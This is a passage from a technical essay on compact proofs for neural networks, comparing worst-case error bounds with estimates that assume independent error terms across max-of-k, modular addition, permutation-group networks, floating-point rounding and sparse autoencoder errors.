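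When all the strategies are pooled, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more understanding certify lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that draws on more of the explanation also skips more of the computation, which loses accuracy unless the explanation is perfect. The cubic proof, for example, certifies an accuracy of 0.953 but uses little more than the split into three paths and the convexity argument. A high bound is therefore evidence of good understanding only in comparison with proofs of similar length.

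### What an independence-based accuracy would need

Gross and colleagues give no accuracy computed under independence, and Wu's estimate of soft accuracy involves no residue. An accuracy that treated EQKE_err as uncorrelated noise would have the form

$$\hat A=\sum_c p_c\,\Pr[\mu_c+\varepsilon_c>0].$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of inputs in case $c$, $\mu_c$ is the correct logit's lead when the network runs without the residue, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the change the residue makes to that lead.

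The sum is valid because probabilities can be averaged even when the cases are dependent, but the dependence affects the uncertainty. One entry of EQKE_err affects every sequence with a given last token and a given token somewhere before it, which is $64^3-63^3=12{,}097$ sequences. If that entry is large, many of these sequences can fail together, so the true accuracy may be further from $\hat A$ than expected if the 17 million inputs were independent.

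Each probability requires a distribution for $\varepsilon_c$, but a norm gives only its typical size. The typical entry of EQKE_err is 0.19, so two unrelated entries typically differ by about 0.27, or 0.048 after scaling. If the closest competitor is one step below the maximum, a difference of this size changes the lead by about 0.4 logits, even for the wrong logit that the competitor helps most (calculated from the typical values above). The residue can therefore change the answer only where the explained part of the network produces a lead near zero, unless an unusually large entry is involved. Estimating how often that happens requires knowing how many inputs have leads near zero and how heavy the tails of the errors are.

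The worst-case proof finds the smallest lead in each case and checks whether the largest error could overturn it. An estimate requires the whole distribution of leads close to zero, which differs within a case as well as between cases. Running the network without its residue on every input would supply that distribution, but with that much computation the researcher could run the real network and get the exact accuracy. So the estimator also needs an approximation of how the inputs are spread that takes little computation, like the bins in Wu's method.

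There is a further assumption, with no counterpart in the calculation of the norm. The residue can turn wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse. If $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent of $\mu$, then for small errors

$$\Pr[\mu+\varepsilon>0]\approx\Pr[\mu>0]-\tfrac12\,\sigma^2f'(0),$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the leads and $f'(0)$ is its slope at zero. Gains and losses cancel to first order, and the estimated accuracy is close to what the explained part achieves alone. A worst-case proof counts every possible change as a loss. But training adjusted the explained part and the residue together to reduce the network's mistakes, so the residue might help on exactly the inputs where the explained part fails. In that case $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are related, and the formula underestimates the real network's accuracy even if the four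 leftover factors have no special alignment with one another.

The estimate also has to be very precise to be useful. These networks fail on about 0.08% of inputs, so an error of 0.1 percentage points would be larger than the whole failure rate. By contrast, the estimate of the norm was still useful with an error of 11%.

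## Doing the comparison for modular addition

The max-of-k networks have no MLP, so their residue passes only through matrix products before reaching the attention scores. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies compact proofs to a network whose main computation happens in an MLP. The paper reports a worst-case bound and the true error for the same neurons, but no independence-based estimate. There are at least two natural ways to calculate one from its figures, and the results differ by a factor of five or more.

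Given two numbers $a$ and $b$, the network outputs the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 59. It is a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons, each of which applies a ReLU, replacing negative numbers with zero. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention weights at ½ for every token, so the attention layer only averages the two inputs. The rest of the network is a linear map, a ReLU and another linear map. They trained it on 80% of the $59^2=3{,}481$ input pairs, and it answers all of them correctly.

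### Adding numbers as angles

Zhong and colleagues described the network's algorithm in 2023 and named it "pizza". The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency 12, for example, the number $a$ sits at $12a/59$ of a full turn. If we write $k$ for the angle $2\pi\cdot12/59$, then $a$ is at angle $ka$ and $b$ at angle $kb$. The point halfway between them lies along the direction $k(a+b)/2$, at a distance of $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$ from the centre. (It may lie in the opposite direction, but the next step removes the difference.) The MLP doubles the angle to $k(a+b)$, and the output layer compares the result with every candidate answer $c$. The logit for $c$ is then proportional to

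$$|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

which is largest at the right answer. If $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is close to the centre and the logits barely differ. The network runs the algorithm at four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22), and two numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at the others.

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and established that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues wanted to know how it does so, because a proof that requires running the MLP on every input isn't compact.

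### Neurons as rectangles

Almost every neuron works at a single frequency, so the 512 neurons fall into four groups. Neuron $i$ has a phase $\phi_i$, which sets the direction on the circle that it responds to. Its output weights have a phase $\psi_i$ of their own, which is almost exactly $2\phi_i$. Leaving aside the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which is the same for the whole group, the neurons of one frequency contribute

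$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi_i)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$$

to the logit for $c$. With more and more neurons spread around the circle, this sum approaches an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The algorithm needs the right-hand side. Each neuron acts as a rectangle under the curve, with a width set by its weight and a height equal to the curve's value at $\phi_i$. At frequency 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, which works out to about 116 neurons in the group.

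To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into $x/2+|x|/2$. The first half integrates to zero, which leaves no sensible scale for a relative error, so they work with the second and study

$$h(\phi)=\big|\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big|\cos(kc+2\phi).$$

The integral of $h$ has an average absolute value of 0.85. A prover who knew nothing about the neurons could replace the integral with zero and be wrong by 0.85 on average, so an error bound is informative only if it is below 0.85, or below 1 when divided by this average.

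### The worst-case bound

Sort the phases and lay the rectangles end to end around the circle, so that neuron $i$ covers the stretch from $v_{i-1}$ to $v_i$. The error of the whole sum is then

$$\Big|\sum_i\int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i}\big(h(x)-h(\phi_i)\big)dx\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i\int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i}\big|h(x)-h(\phi_i)\big|\,dx\;\le\;2\sum_i\int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i}|x-\phi_i|\,dx.$$

The first inequality ignores all cancellation, both between rectangles and within each one. The second holds because the slope of $h$ is at most 2 in absolute value, so $h$ changes by at most twice the distance from $\phi_i$.

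The last integral is half the sum of the squared distances from $\phi_i$ to the two ends of its stretch if $\phi_i$ lies inside the stretch, and half the difference of those squares if it lies outside. (The published formula swaps the two cases, which is apparently a misprint.) Because $h$ repeats every half turn, Yip and colleagues also fold the circle in two, which makes the rectangles narrower. They then shift the rectangles to the position that gives the smallest bound.

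The output phases don't exactly match $2\phi_i$. Since a cosine never changes by more than its angle does, the mismatch adds at most $\sum_i w_i|\psi_i-2\phi_i|$ to the error. This bound doesn't depend on the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, so one pass through the neurons covers every combination.

| | Frequency 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
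| Worst-case bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Part of the bound due to phase mismatch (arithmetic) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Gap: bound divided by true error (arithmetic) | 14 | 16 | 11 | 16 |

The true errors were computed by brute force and are reported to only one significant digit, so the gaps are approximate. An appendix gives separate errors for the sine half of the output, and the gaps calculated from those range from 8 to 20.

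At frequency 12, most of the bound comes from rectangles whose centres are far from their neurons' phases. Working backwards from the published figure gives an average distance of 0.037 radians between a point on the folded circle and the phase of the neuron that covers it. The rectangles are about 0.027 radians wide, so if each were centred on its neuron's phase, the average distance would be about 0.007.

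Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of numerical integration. They would like to centre every rectangle on its own phase, but then some rectangles would overlap and parts of the curve would be left uncovered. Where an overlap sits next to an uncovered part, the excess and the shortfall partly cancel. They don't know how to compute this cancellation efficiently, and the bound they got by working with uneven coverage was too crude to help.

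Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different seeds, and the pattern holds in most of them. In 100 networks, every neuron has the same main frequency on the input and output sides, and in another 27, fewer than ten neurons are exceptions. The 100 networks contain 358 frequency groups, of which 295 have true errors below 0.1. For those 295 groups, the median bound is 0.40, against 0.85 for the prover who knows nothing. (Both figures are on the paper's unnormalised scale. In the table's units, the median is 0.47.) The researchers selected these groups for fitting the explanation, so the median is weak evidence about the networks that don't fit.

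### Presuming independent signs

Suppose each rectangle's error is as large as the worst-case bound allows, but the signs are independent. With about 120 errors of similar size, the square-root rule divides the bound by $\sqrt{120}\approx11$. This gives estimates of 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04 for the four frequencies, close to the true errors of 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. We calculated these figures from published totals, and someone with the weights should check them.

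The agreement is partly luck. The curve is usually less steep than the limit of 2. Its root-mean-square slope is 1.12, so the bound overstates the typical error by a factor of about 1.8 before any cancellation. Correcting for this lowers the estimates to between 0.02 and 0.04, below the true errors at every frequency. Correlation between neighbours could explain the shortfall. If a run of rectangles has drifted off centre in the same direction, and the curve is rising along the whole run, their errors all have the same sign.

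### Presuming independent phases

We can instead presume that the phases themselves are independent random points on the circle, and give every neuron the same weight. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that phases in trained two-layer networks are independently and uniformly distributed across neurons.

The phases in Yip and colleagues' network also look randomly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. The standard deviation would be zero if the phases were evenly spaced, and about equal to the mean if they were independent and random.

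Under this assumption, the sum is $2\pi$ times the average of $n$ random values of $h$. The mean of $h^2$ over the circle is exactly ¼. Subtracting the square of the mean of $h$, which is 0.02 on average, leaves a standard deviation of 0.48. The typical error is therefore

$$\frac{2\pi\times0.48}{\sqrt{116}}\approx0.28,$$

or 0.33 as a fraction of the average integral. For the other frequencies, which have about 132 neurons each on average, it is 0.31. The true errors are six to ten times smaller, even though they are the largest over all inputs and the estimate is only a typical value. By a rough calculation, random phases would give four errors as small as these about once in 10,000 tries.

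Breaking $h$ into waves shows why the estimate fails. As $\phi$ goes once around the circle, $h$ is a constant plus waves that repeat two, four, six and more times. The constant produces the integral, and the waves produce the error. The largest wave contributes

$$4\times\text{the weighted average of }\cos(2\phi_i+kc),$$

and the later ones shrink quickly. For 116 random phases this average would typically be 0.07, but to match the true error at frequency 12 it has to be about 0.01. The neurons can be as unevenly spaced as random points and still be almost perfectly balanced in this respect.

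In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) find such a balance in two-layer networks that add modulo 23. They report that within each frequency group, the averages of the cosine and sine of $\phi$, $2\phi$, $3\phi$ and $4\phi$ are all close to zero, and they prove that this symmetry cancels the noise from individual neurons. Their 512 neurons cover 11 frequencies, so each group has about 47 neurons, and chance alone would bring these averages down to about 0.1.

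In Yip and colleagues' network, the weights may partly compensate for uneven spacing between the neurons' phases. Treating the sum as an integral requires each neuron's weight to be roughly proportional to the space around its phase, so that neurons count for more where phases are sparse. The assumption of equal weights excludes this compensation.

The same neurons give an estimate of 0.06 if we assume the signs of the errors are independent, and 0.33 if we assume the phases are. Training chose the phases and weights together to make the sum accurate, so assuming independent phases leaves out that coordination. The estimate from independent signs includes some of it because it starts from the measured positions and widths of the rectangles. For 116 random phases with equal weights, the worst-case bound would be about 1.0 (another rough calculation), only 3 times the typical error. In the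 trained network the ratio is 14, because its errors cancel much better than random ones would.

The waves could also give a tighter proof, which Yip and colleagues don't attempt. A prover can compute the weighted averages for the first 40 waves exactly, with one pass through the neurons for each, and assume the worst case only for the rest. The remaining waves are so weak that they can add at most about 0.06 to the relative error. The amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The prover would also have to add the error from the phase mismatch, and would have to run the calculation on the real weights to find out how tight the total bound is.

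### What the bound leaves out

This bound covers only the integration step in the MLP, one frequency at a time, so none of these figures is an accuracy. The bound leaves out the $x/2$ half of the ReLU, the MLP's bias, each neuron's weaker frequencies, and the connections that carry the embeddings around the MLP. Yip and colleagues list most of these as future work. They propose writing every matrix as an explained part plus noise, then determining what a prover can guarantee about the noise terms and how large those terms are in practice.

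Some of the omitted terms help the network. The pizza formula accounts for 86% of the variance in the network's logits, while $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ without the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$ accounts for 98%. If we keep only the $|x|$ half of the ReLU, the pizza formula accounts for 99% and the simpler one for 85%.

Yip and colleagues trace the difference to a second frequency in each neuron, usually double the main one. Its contribution is

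$$-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c)),$$

before scaling by the strength of that second frequency. When $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, $\cos(k(a-b))$ is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer exactly where the pizza formula gives it almost no lead. A proof that treated the second frequency as noise and assumed the worst about it would count a helpful term as a harmful one.

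### Certified accuracy for group operations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, 2024) do certify accuracy for networks that compose permutations. A group is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element, and the integers under addition modulo 59 are one example. Their main example is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, with the operation of doing one rearrangement after another. They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and tested them on all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

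Two published explanations of such networks disagreed. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each neuron detects cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, and each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of these vectors. In one case, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each of the five objects.

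This structure makes the proof much shorter. The network sums over all pairs of vectors, and changing the inputs only reorders the terms of the sum. The margin between the right answer and a wrong one therefore depends on how the two answers differ, not on which two permutations were the input. If a network follows the explanation exactly, one forward pass establishes its margin for all 14,400 inputs.

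Real networks follow the algorithm only approximately. The proof builds an idealised copy of the network, computes the copy's margin, and bounds how far the real logits can be from the copy's. It then counts the inputs on which the margin exceeds the bound.

| Proof | Mean certified accuracy | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Shuffled vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

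The 50.4% is an average over very different results. The proof certifies at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many do not fit the explanation. In some, a vector varies across the neurons in a group when it should be the same for all of them. In others, some of the pairs are missing, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the sum by an integral, as the modular-addition network does. For the 55 networks with neither defect, the mean certified accuracy is 91.7%.

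The coset explanation gave a vacuous bound for every network. The idealised copies had positive margins, but the bound on their distance from the real networks was larger than those margins. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence against the explanation, because they may have translated it into a proof more pessimistically than necessary.

Ablation-style experiments hadn't settled the matter either. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions such as swapping the two embeddings or flipping their signs. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. The results again pointed toward the coset account, even though it can't be true of these networks, because 53 is prime and the group has no nontrivial proper subgroups to form cosets from.

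The distance bound is a worst-case bound, like those for max-of-k. Part of the error in each logit is a dot product between 128 weight errors and 128 activations, and the proof bounds it by the product of the lengths of the two vectors. If the weight errors were uncorrelated with mean zero, the typical dot product would be smaller than this by a factor of $\sqrt{128}\approx11$. The largest of 120 such logit errors would be nearly three times the typical one, so the bound would be about four times too large. This factor is calculated, and the published results don't test it. In the networks that fit the explanation, the margins are mostly wide enough that this looseness doesn't matter.

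Wu and colleagues tried two ways of bounding the cross-entropy loss, which also measures how confident the network is, but neither gave a meaningful result. They obtained non-vacuous accuracy bounds for two smaller groups, $S_4$ and $A_5$, but the explanation failed on 48% of the $S_4$ networks and 78% of the $A_5$ networks.

### Language models

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* attempts a similar proof for a language model with 33 million parameters. The prover compares the real activations at each layer with a reconstruction from learned features. If the reconstruction is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ at one layer, then at the next it is off by at most

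$$\varepsilon_l=K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error it introduces. Every layer thus multiplies the worst case it inherits. The bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

Much of $\tau_l$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The proof handles the strongest feature at each neuron exactly and assumes the worst case for the others. With a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total, so most of the neuron's input falls under the worst-case term. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raises the share to 80% but increases reconstruction error by 20%.

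The penalty shrinks the residue rather than improving the method used to bound it. Gross told Filan in 2025 that projects he advises were trying something related, fine-tuning networks until their leftover noise is weak enough for a proof.

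## Testing whether the error terms are uncorrelated

For modular addition, presuming independent signs gave an estimate near the true error, while presuming independent phases gave an estimate six to ten times too high. A researcher can find out which presumption fits by measuring the errors on a sample of inputs, which takes far less computation than brute force.

Take $N$ random inputs and record, for each, the $n$ error terms $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ that the prover wants to add up. Then compute

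$$V=\frac{\text{average over inputs of }\big(\sum_i\delta_i\big)^2}{\text{average over inputs of }\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

If the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, $V$ is about 1. Otherwise the square-root rule is wrong by a factor of $\sqrt V$. $V$ reaches $n$ when all the errors are equal and falls to 0 when they cancel exactly.

$V$ detects correlations that are too small to detect pair by pair. With 1,000 inputs, sampling noise changes an estimated correlation by about 0.03, so a true correlation of 0.01 between two errors can't be detected. But if every pair among 100 errors has that correlation, $V$ is 1.99, and sampling noise changes $V$ by only about 4%. Computing $V$ takes about $Nn$ operations, while computing every pairwise correlation takes about $Nn^2/2$.

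### Where rounding errors follow the square root

Researchers have compared the factors $n$ and $\sqrt n$ for longest in rounding-error analysis. Higham and Mary computed inner products of random vectors in single precision, for lengths up to about 100,000. With entries between 0 and 1, the error grew like $\sqrt n$. Their theorem guarantees its bound with high probability only when the constant $\lambda$ is about 6 or more, but the bound held with $\lambda=1$ in all but one of 5,000 runs, and with $\lambda=1.02$ in that one. For matrix-vector products, 63 of 500 runs exceeded the bound with $\lambda=1$, and none exceeded it with $\lambda=1.24$.

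Random vectors are an easy test, because random data scramble the low-order digits on which rounding errors depend. Higham and Mary therefore also factorised 1,139 matrices from real applications and solved linear systems with 944 of them. The bound with $\lambda=1$ failed for two factorisations and one linear system, while the bound with $\lambda=2.26$ held in every case. These results are weaker evidence of uncorrelated errors than they seem, because the bound often exceeded the actual error by a few orders of magnitude, and moderately correlated errors would also have satisfied it.

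The growth rate of the total error can mislead unless we also know how large the individual errors are. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, explain that each rounding error is proportional to the running total at that step. After $i$ steps, the running total grows like $i$ for numbers between 0 and 1, but only like $\sqrt i$ for numbers between −1 and 1 that average zero, so the individual errors are smaller in the second case. The error of the sum, relative to the sum of the absolute values, then hardly grows with $n$, which could otherwise suggest that the errors cancel better than independent ones would. $V$ avoids this confusion because its denominator contains the actual sizes of the errors.

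They use the same analysis to derive a better way of multiplying matrices. They subtract each row's average, multiply, and then add back the averages' contribution. In their experiments, this could reduce the error by several orders of magnitude. A prover who subtracts a shared pattern before estimating what remains does something similar.

### A non-zero mean

Higham and Mary found that the square-root bound fails for inner products of length $10^8$ with entries between 0 and 1. The error follows the bound for about the first million terms, then grows faster than the bound for any choice of $\lambda$.

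The running total has become too large for the terms being added to it. Once it reaches $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2 apart, and adding any product below 1 leaves the total unchanged. The true total of $10^8$ such products is about 25 million, which the computed total can never reach (our calculation). Well before that point, rounding lowers the total more than it raises it, so the errors have a negative average. In half precision, the problem starts at around 10,000 terms.

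A bias large enough to matter is hard to detect in one set of errors. If $n$ errors have standard deviation $s$, chance moves their average by about $s/\sqrt n$. A bias of that size could pass for chance, but it adds $s\sqrt n$ to the total, as much as the random part does. To detect it, the researcher needs to repeat the measurement on other inputs or other networks. Averaging over 1,000 independent inputs shrinks the chance fluctuation by a factor of about 32, which makes the bias easy to see.

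Errors with nonzero means can raise $V$ even when they are independent, so we subtract each term's average over the inputs and recompute $V$. For 100 independent errors with a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.01, $V$ is 4.8 before the subtraction and 1 after it. If $V$ stays high after the subtraction, the errors are correlated.

*Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) builds the mean and variance of the errors into the bound instead of assuming a zero mean, though it still treats the errors as independent. *Beyond atol and rtol* measures, for several low-precision computations, how much wider the error limits become without the independence assumption. The limits become 2.2 to 2.8 times wider for matrix products in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, and 4.4 times wider for a cross-entropy loss.

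### A shared cause

Suppose an explanation omits one feature that accounts for a tenth of the variance of each of 100 error terms. If the feature shifts all the terms in the same direction, every pair has a correlation of 0.1 and $V$ is 10.9.

Higham and Mary give a simple example with vectors whose entries are all equal. The computer adds the same number repeatedly and makes the same rounding error each time until the running total crosses a power of two. The total error therefore grows linearly between crossings, and at each crossing it may continue in the same direction or reverse. Here too, the total error outgrows the square-root bound.

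Copying a rounded number has the same effect, because every copy carries the same error. *Beyond atol and rtol* includes a test program that copies a value to many positions and then adds the copies. When the analysis treated the copies' errors as independent, the error in a correct result was 5.6 times its limit. When the analysis tracked their common origin, the error was 47% of the limit. Ignoring common origins made no difference on the paper's other programs, because they rarely add error components that share an origin. The paper notes that multiplying a matrix by its own transpose would add such components.

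The attention scores in max-of-k come close to that case, since nearly the same embedding table appears at both ends of the product. If the two copies interact, the effect should show up first in the 64 diagonal entries of EQKE_err, where the query and key tokens are the same. A researcher can compare the average of these entries with the average of the others.

$V$ can fail to reveal a shared cause. If the neglected feature pushes half of the 100 terms up and the other half down, its contributions cancel and $V$ is 0.9. In a different total, such as the lead over another wrong logit, the same errors may have different signs and not cancel. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 10.9 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the signs.

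We can judge whether an eigenvalue is large by comparing it with the eigenvalues we get after shuffling the errors, which means randomly reordering each term's $N$ values separately from the others. Shuffling keeps every term's distribution but removes any dependence between terms. With 100 terms and 1,000 inputs, independent errors give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.7, so a value of 10.9 would be unmistakably large.

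### Errors that training aligned or cancelled

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, examine a case with both a shared direction and a bias. Users had reported for over two years that training GPT-2, a small language model, in the 16-bit format BF16 with a fast attention algorithm could run normally for thousands of steps and then collapse. Qiu and Yao reproduced the collapse with a fixed order of training data, then replaced parts of the computation with 32-bit versions until training no longer failed. They found that a single product in the second layer's attention caused the failure.

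The error in the update to that layer's query matrix is a sum over tokens,

$$\alpha\sum_T c_T\,M_T,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor, $c_T$ is a rounding error and $M_T$ is a rank-one matrix. If the $M_T$ had pointed in unrelated directions, or the $c_T$ had averaged zero, most of the sum would have cancelled. Instead the $M_T$ were nearly the same for different tokens and training steps, and over the 100 steps around the failure the running total of the $c_T$ kept rising. The weights drifted in one direction until training broke down.

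The bias arose when several tokens shared the highest attention score. The algorithm gives each of these tokens an unnormalised weight of exactly 1, then adds mostly negative numbers whose low-order digits make the sums round in the same direction. Qiu and Yao changed the softmax so that no weight equals 1, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic, and training then stayed stable for 600,000 steps. They studied only one kind of failure in one family of models, but the repair is good evidence for the cause because it removed the bias without changing the rest of the computation.

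Training can also make errors cancel, as the neurons' errors do in modular addition. A test for both alignment and cancellation multiplies each error term by +1 or −1 at random, recomputes the total, and repeats this a thousand times. Over all possible sign choices, the root-mean-square total is exactly $(\sum_i\delta_i^2)^{1/2}$, so the sampled totals show the range that the square-root rule predicts for errors of these sizes. A real total near the top of the range suggests alignment and one near zero suggests cancellation, although a single total can fall in either place by chance. For errors that pass through a product of matrices, the random rotations proposed for EQKE_err serve the same purpose.

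### Worst inputs and heavy tails

A proof has to cover the worst input, even if the errors are independent on a typical one. Suppose each of the 17 million max-of-k inputs had its own independent set of 100 errors, each of size 0.01 with a random sign. The typical total would be 0.1, but the largest of the 17 million would be a little over 0.5, about half the worst-case bound of 1. With 20 errors instead of 100, there would be only about a million possible sign patterns, so some input would almost certainly reach the worst case.

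Higham and Mary face the same problem when they want a bound that holds for every entry of a large computation. Their $\lambda$ then has to grow like $\sqrt{\log n}$, slowly enough that $\lambda=13$ is enough for linear systems with up to $10^{10}$ unknowns. That figure applies to errors that nobody has selected. An optimiser that searches for bad inputs can find larger totals than random sampling does, so the check is to run such a search and compare its result with the largest total in the random sample.

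Heavy tails make every sample-based check less reliable. If a large error occurs on one input in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no such error. *Beyond atol and rtol* reports no false alarms in 33,960 runs per graphics processor. If the runs were independent, this rules out a false-alarm rate above roughly one in 11,000, but the target in the paper's analysis is one in a million. The runs are also a weak test of the square-root rule, because a single final rounding step dominated most of the error limits.

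An unrepresentative sample can be worse than a small one. The same paper set error tolerances using inputs drawn from a normal distribution, as a developer might. These tolerances rejected 18–20% of correct results on a wider range of inputs, and 63–88% on inputs with nearly constant rows, which magnify rounding errors. Limits calculated separately for each input rejected no correct results.

The table gives a check for each failure. The computation listed for each check excludes collecting the errors, which requires running the network and its explained part on all $N$ inputs.

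| Failure | Sign of it | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero mean | the total grows like $n$, with the same sign on most inputs | subtract each term's average and recompute $V$ | about $Nn$ |
| Shared cause | one eigenvalue far above the rest | compare the largest eigenvalue with its value after shuffling | about $Nn^2$ per shuffle |
| Alignment or cancellation from training | the real total is unusual among randomised versions | random signs for sums, random rotations for products | $n$ per set of signs on one input; one matrix product per rotation |
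| Selection of the worst input | a search finds totals far above the largest in the sample | optimise the input and compare | one run per input tried |
| Heavy tails | a few errors dominate the sum of squares | find the share held by the largest 1%, which is about 8% for normal errors | sorting the $Nn$ errors |

### The errors of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation of a language model, the vector computed for one token at one layer, as a sum of a few features. The SAE's error is the part of the activation that this sum leaves unexplained, much like EQKE_err. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that replacing activations with their SAE approximations can degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%, and describes the errors as poorly understood.

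*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts the debate over whether these errors act like random noise. Gurnee reported in 2024 that inserting an SAE's reconstruction harms a model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. In GPT-2 small, the reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. One possible reason was that SAE errors, unlike the random ones, are correlated across tokens and compound. But replacing only one token's activation still left a gap of more than a factor of two, so compounding between tokens can't be the whole explanation.

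Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, replied with a different baseline. They moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared.

The choice of baseline matters because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error $e$, the change in the predictions is roughly $\tfrac12e^\top He$, where the matrix $H$ describes the sensitivity. If the predictions depend equally on 192 of an activation's 768 directions and ignore the rest, a fully random error has, on average, a quarter of its squared length in the directions that matter. An error of the same length that is confined to those directions but otherwise random changes the predictions four times as much on average. Real activations vary mostly in directions that the model uses, and the second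 baseline accounts for this.

So the replies remove the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but they don't show that the errors are uncorrelated with one another or with the activation. A stricter baseline would shuffle the SAE's errors across tokens, so that each activation gets the error from a different token. This preserves the errors' lengths and directions and breaks only their link to the input. It takes one run of the model per text, the same as the original experiments.

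Engels and colleagues tested how well an SAE's error can be predicted linearly from its input activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, fitted linear predictions on 150,000 of them and tested on the rest. Linear functions of the activation explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15–72% of the variation in the error vector itself. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

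This kind of predictability doesn't by itself invalidate the square-root rule. If an explanation simply left out some principal components of the activations, a linear map would predict the error perfectly, but the error would be uncorrelated with the explained part, and its components would be uncorrelated with each other. The results do rule out full independence, because the errors are large on the same tokens. An estimate based on their average size will therefore be too low where the explanation is worst.

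The part of the error that no linear map could predict looks more like noise. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the SAEs grew with the number of active features per token fixed. New SAEs trained on it learned less interpretable features and reconstructed it less well. But Engels and colleagues could reduce it using the SAE outputs from earlier layers, so some of it still depends on the model's earlier computation. It also harmed the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

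Later work suggests that an SAE can miss real features without the size of its error revealing it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth recovered 99.9% of the features. In a harder version of the test, it recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and the paper concludes that the training objective favours frequent features. A missed feature adds error in the same direction whenever it is active, so those errors share a cause.

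*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several SAEs and reports better reconstructions, which points to another check. If $K$ SAEs have errors of equal size and any two have correlation $\rho$, the squared error of their average is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

times that of a single SAE. With uncorrelated errors, eight SAEs would cut it to an eighth. The level at which it stops falling is $\rho$, the share of the error that all the SAEs have in common. The main cost is training the extra SAEs.

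### What carries over to compact proofs

Rounding errors add up in the same way as the error terms in a compact proof, but they arise differently. Constantinides, Dahlqvist and colleagues (2021) prove that a rounding error is generally close to uncorrelated with the random quantity being rounded. No comparable theorem covers the residue of a trained network, whose weights an optimiser adjusted together. Even for ordinary rounding, *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021) calls the square-root bound only a rule of thumb. The rounding experiments therefore justify the calculation once the errors are known to be roughly uncorrelated, and they show which patterns in the data to look for, but they are poor evidence that a network's residue is uncorrelated.

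SAE errors are comparable to a proof's error terms in that both are what an explanation of a trained network leaves unexplained. But the published experiments measure how much SAE errors harm a model and how well the activation predicts them. They don't measure $V$ for the terms that a proof adds up. The most useful lesson for a prover is to estimate error sizes separately for each token or input, as the row lengths of $A_1$ would allow for EQKE_err.

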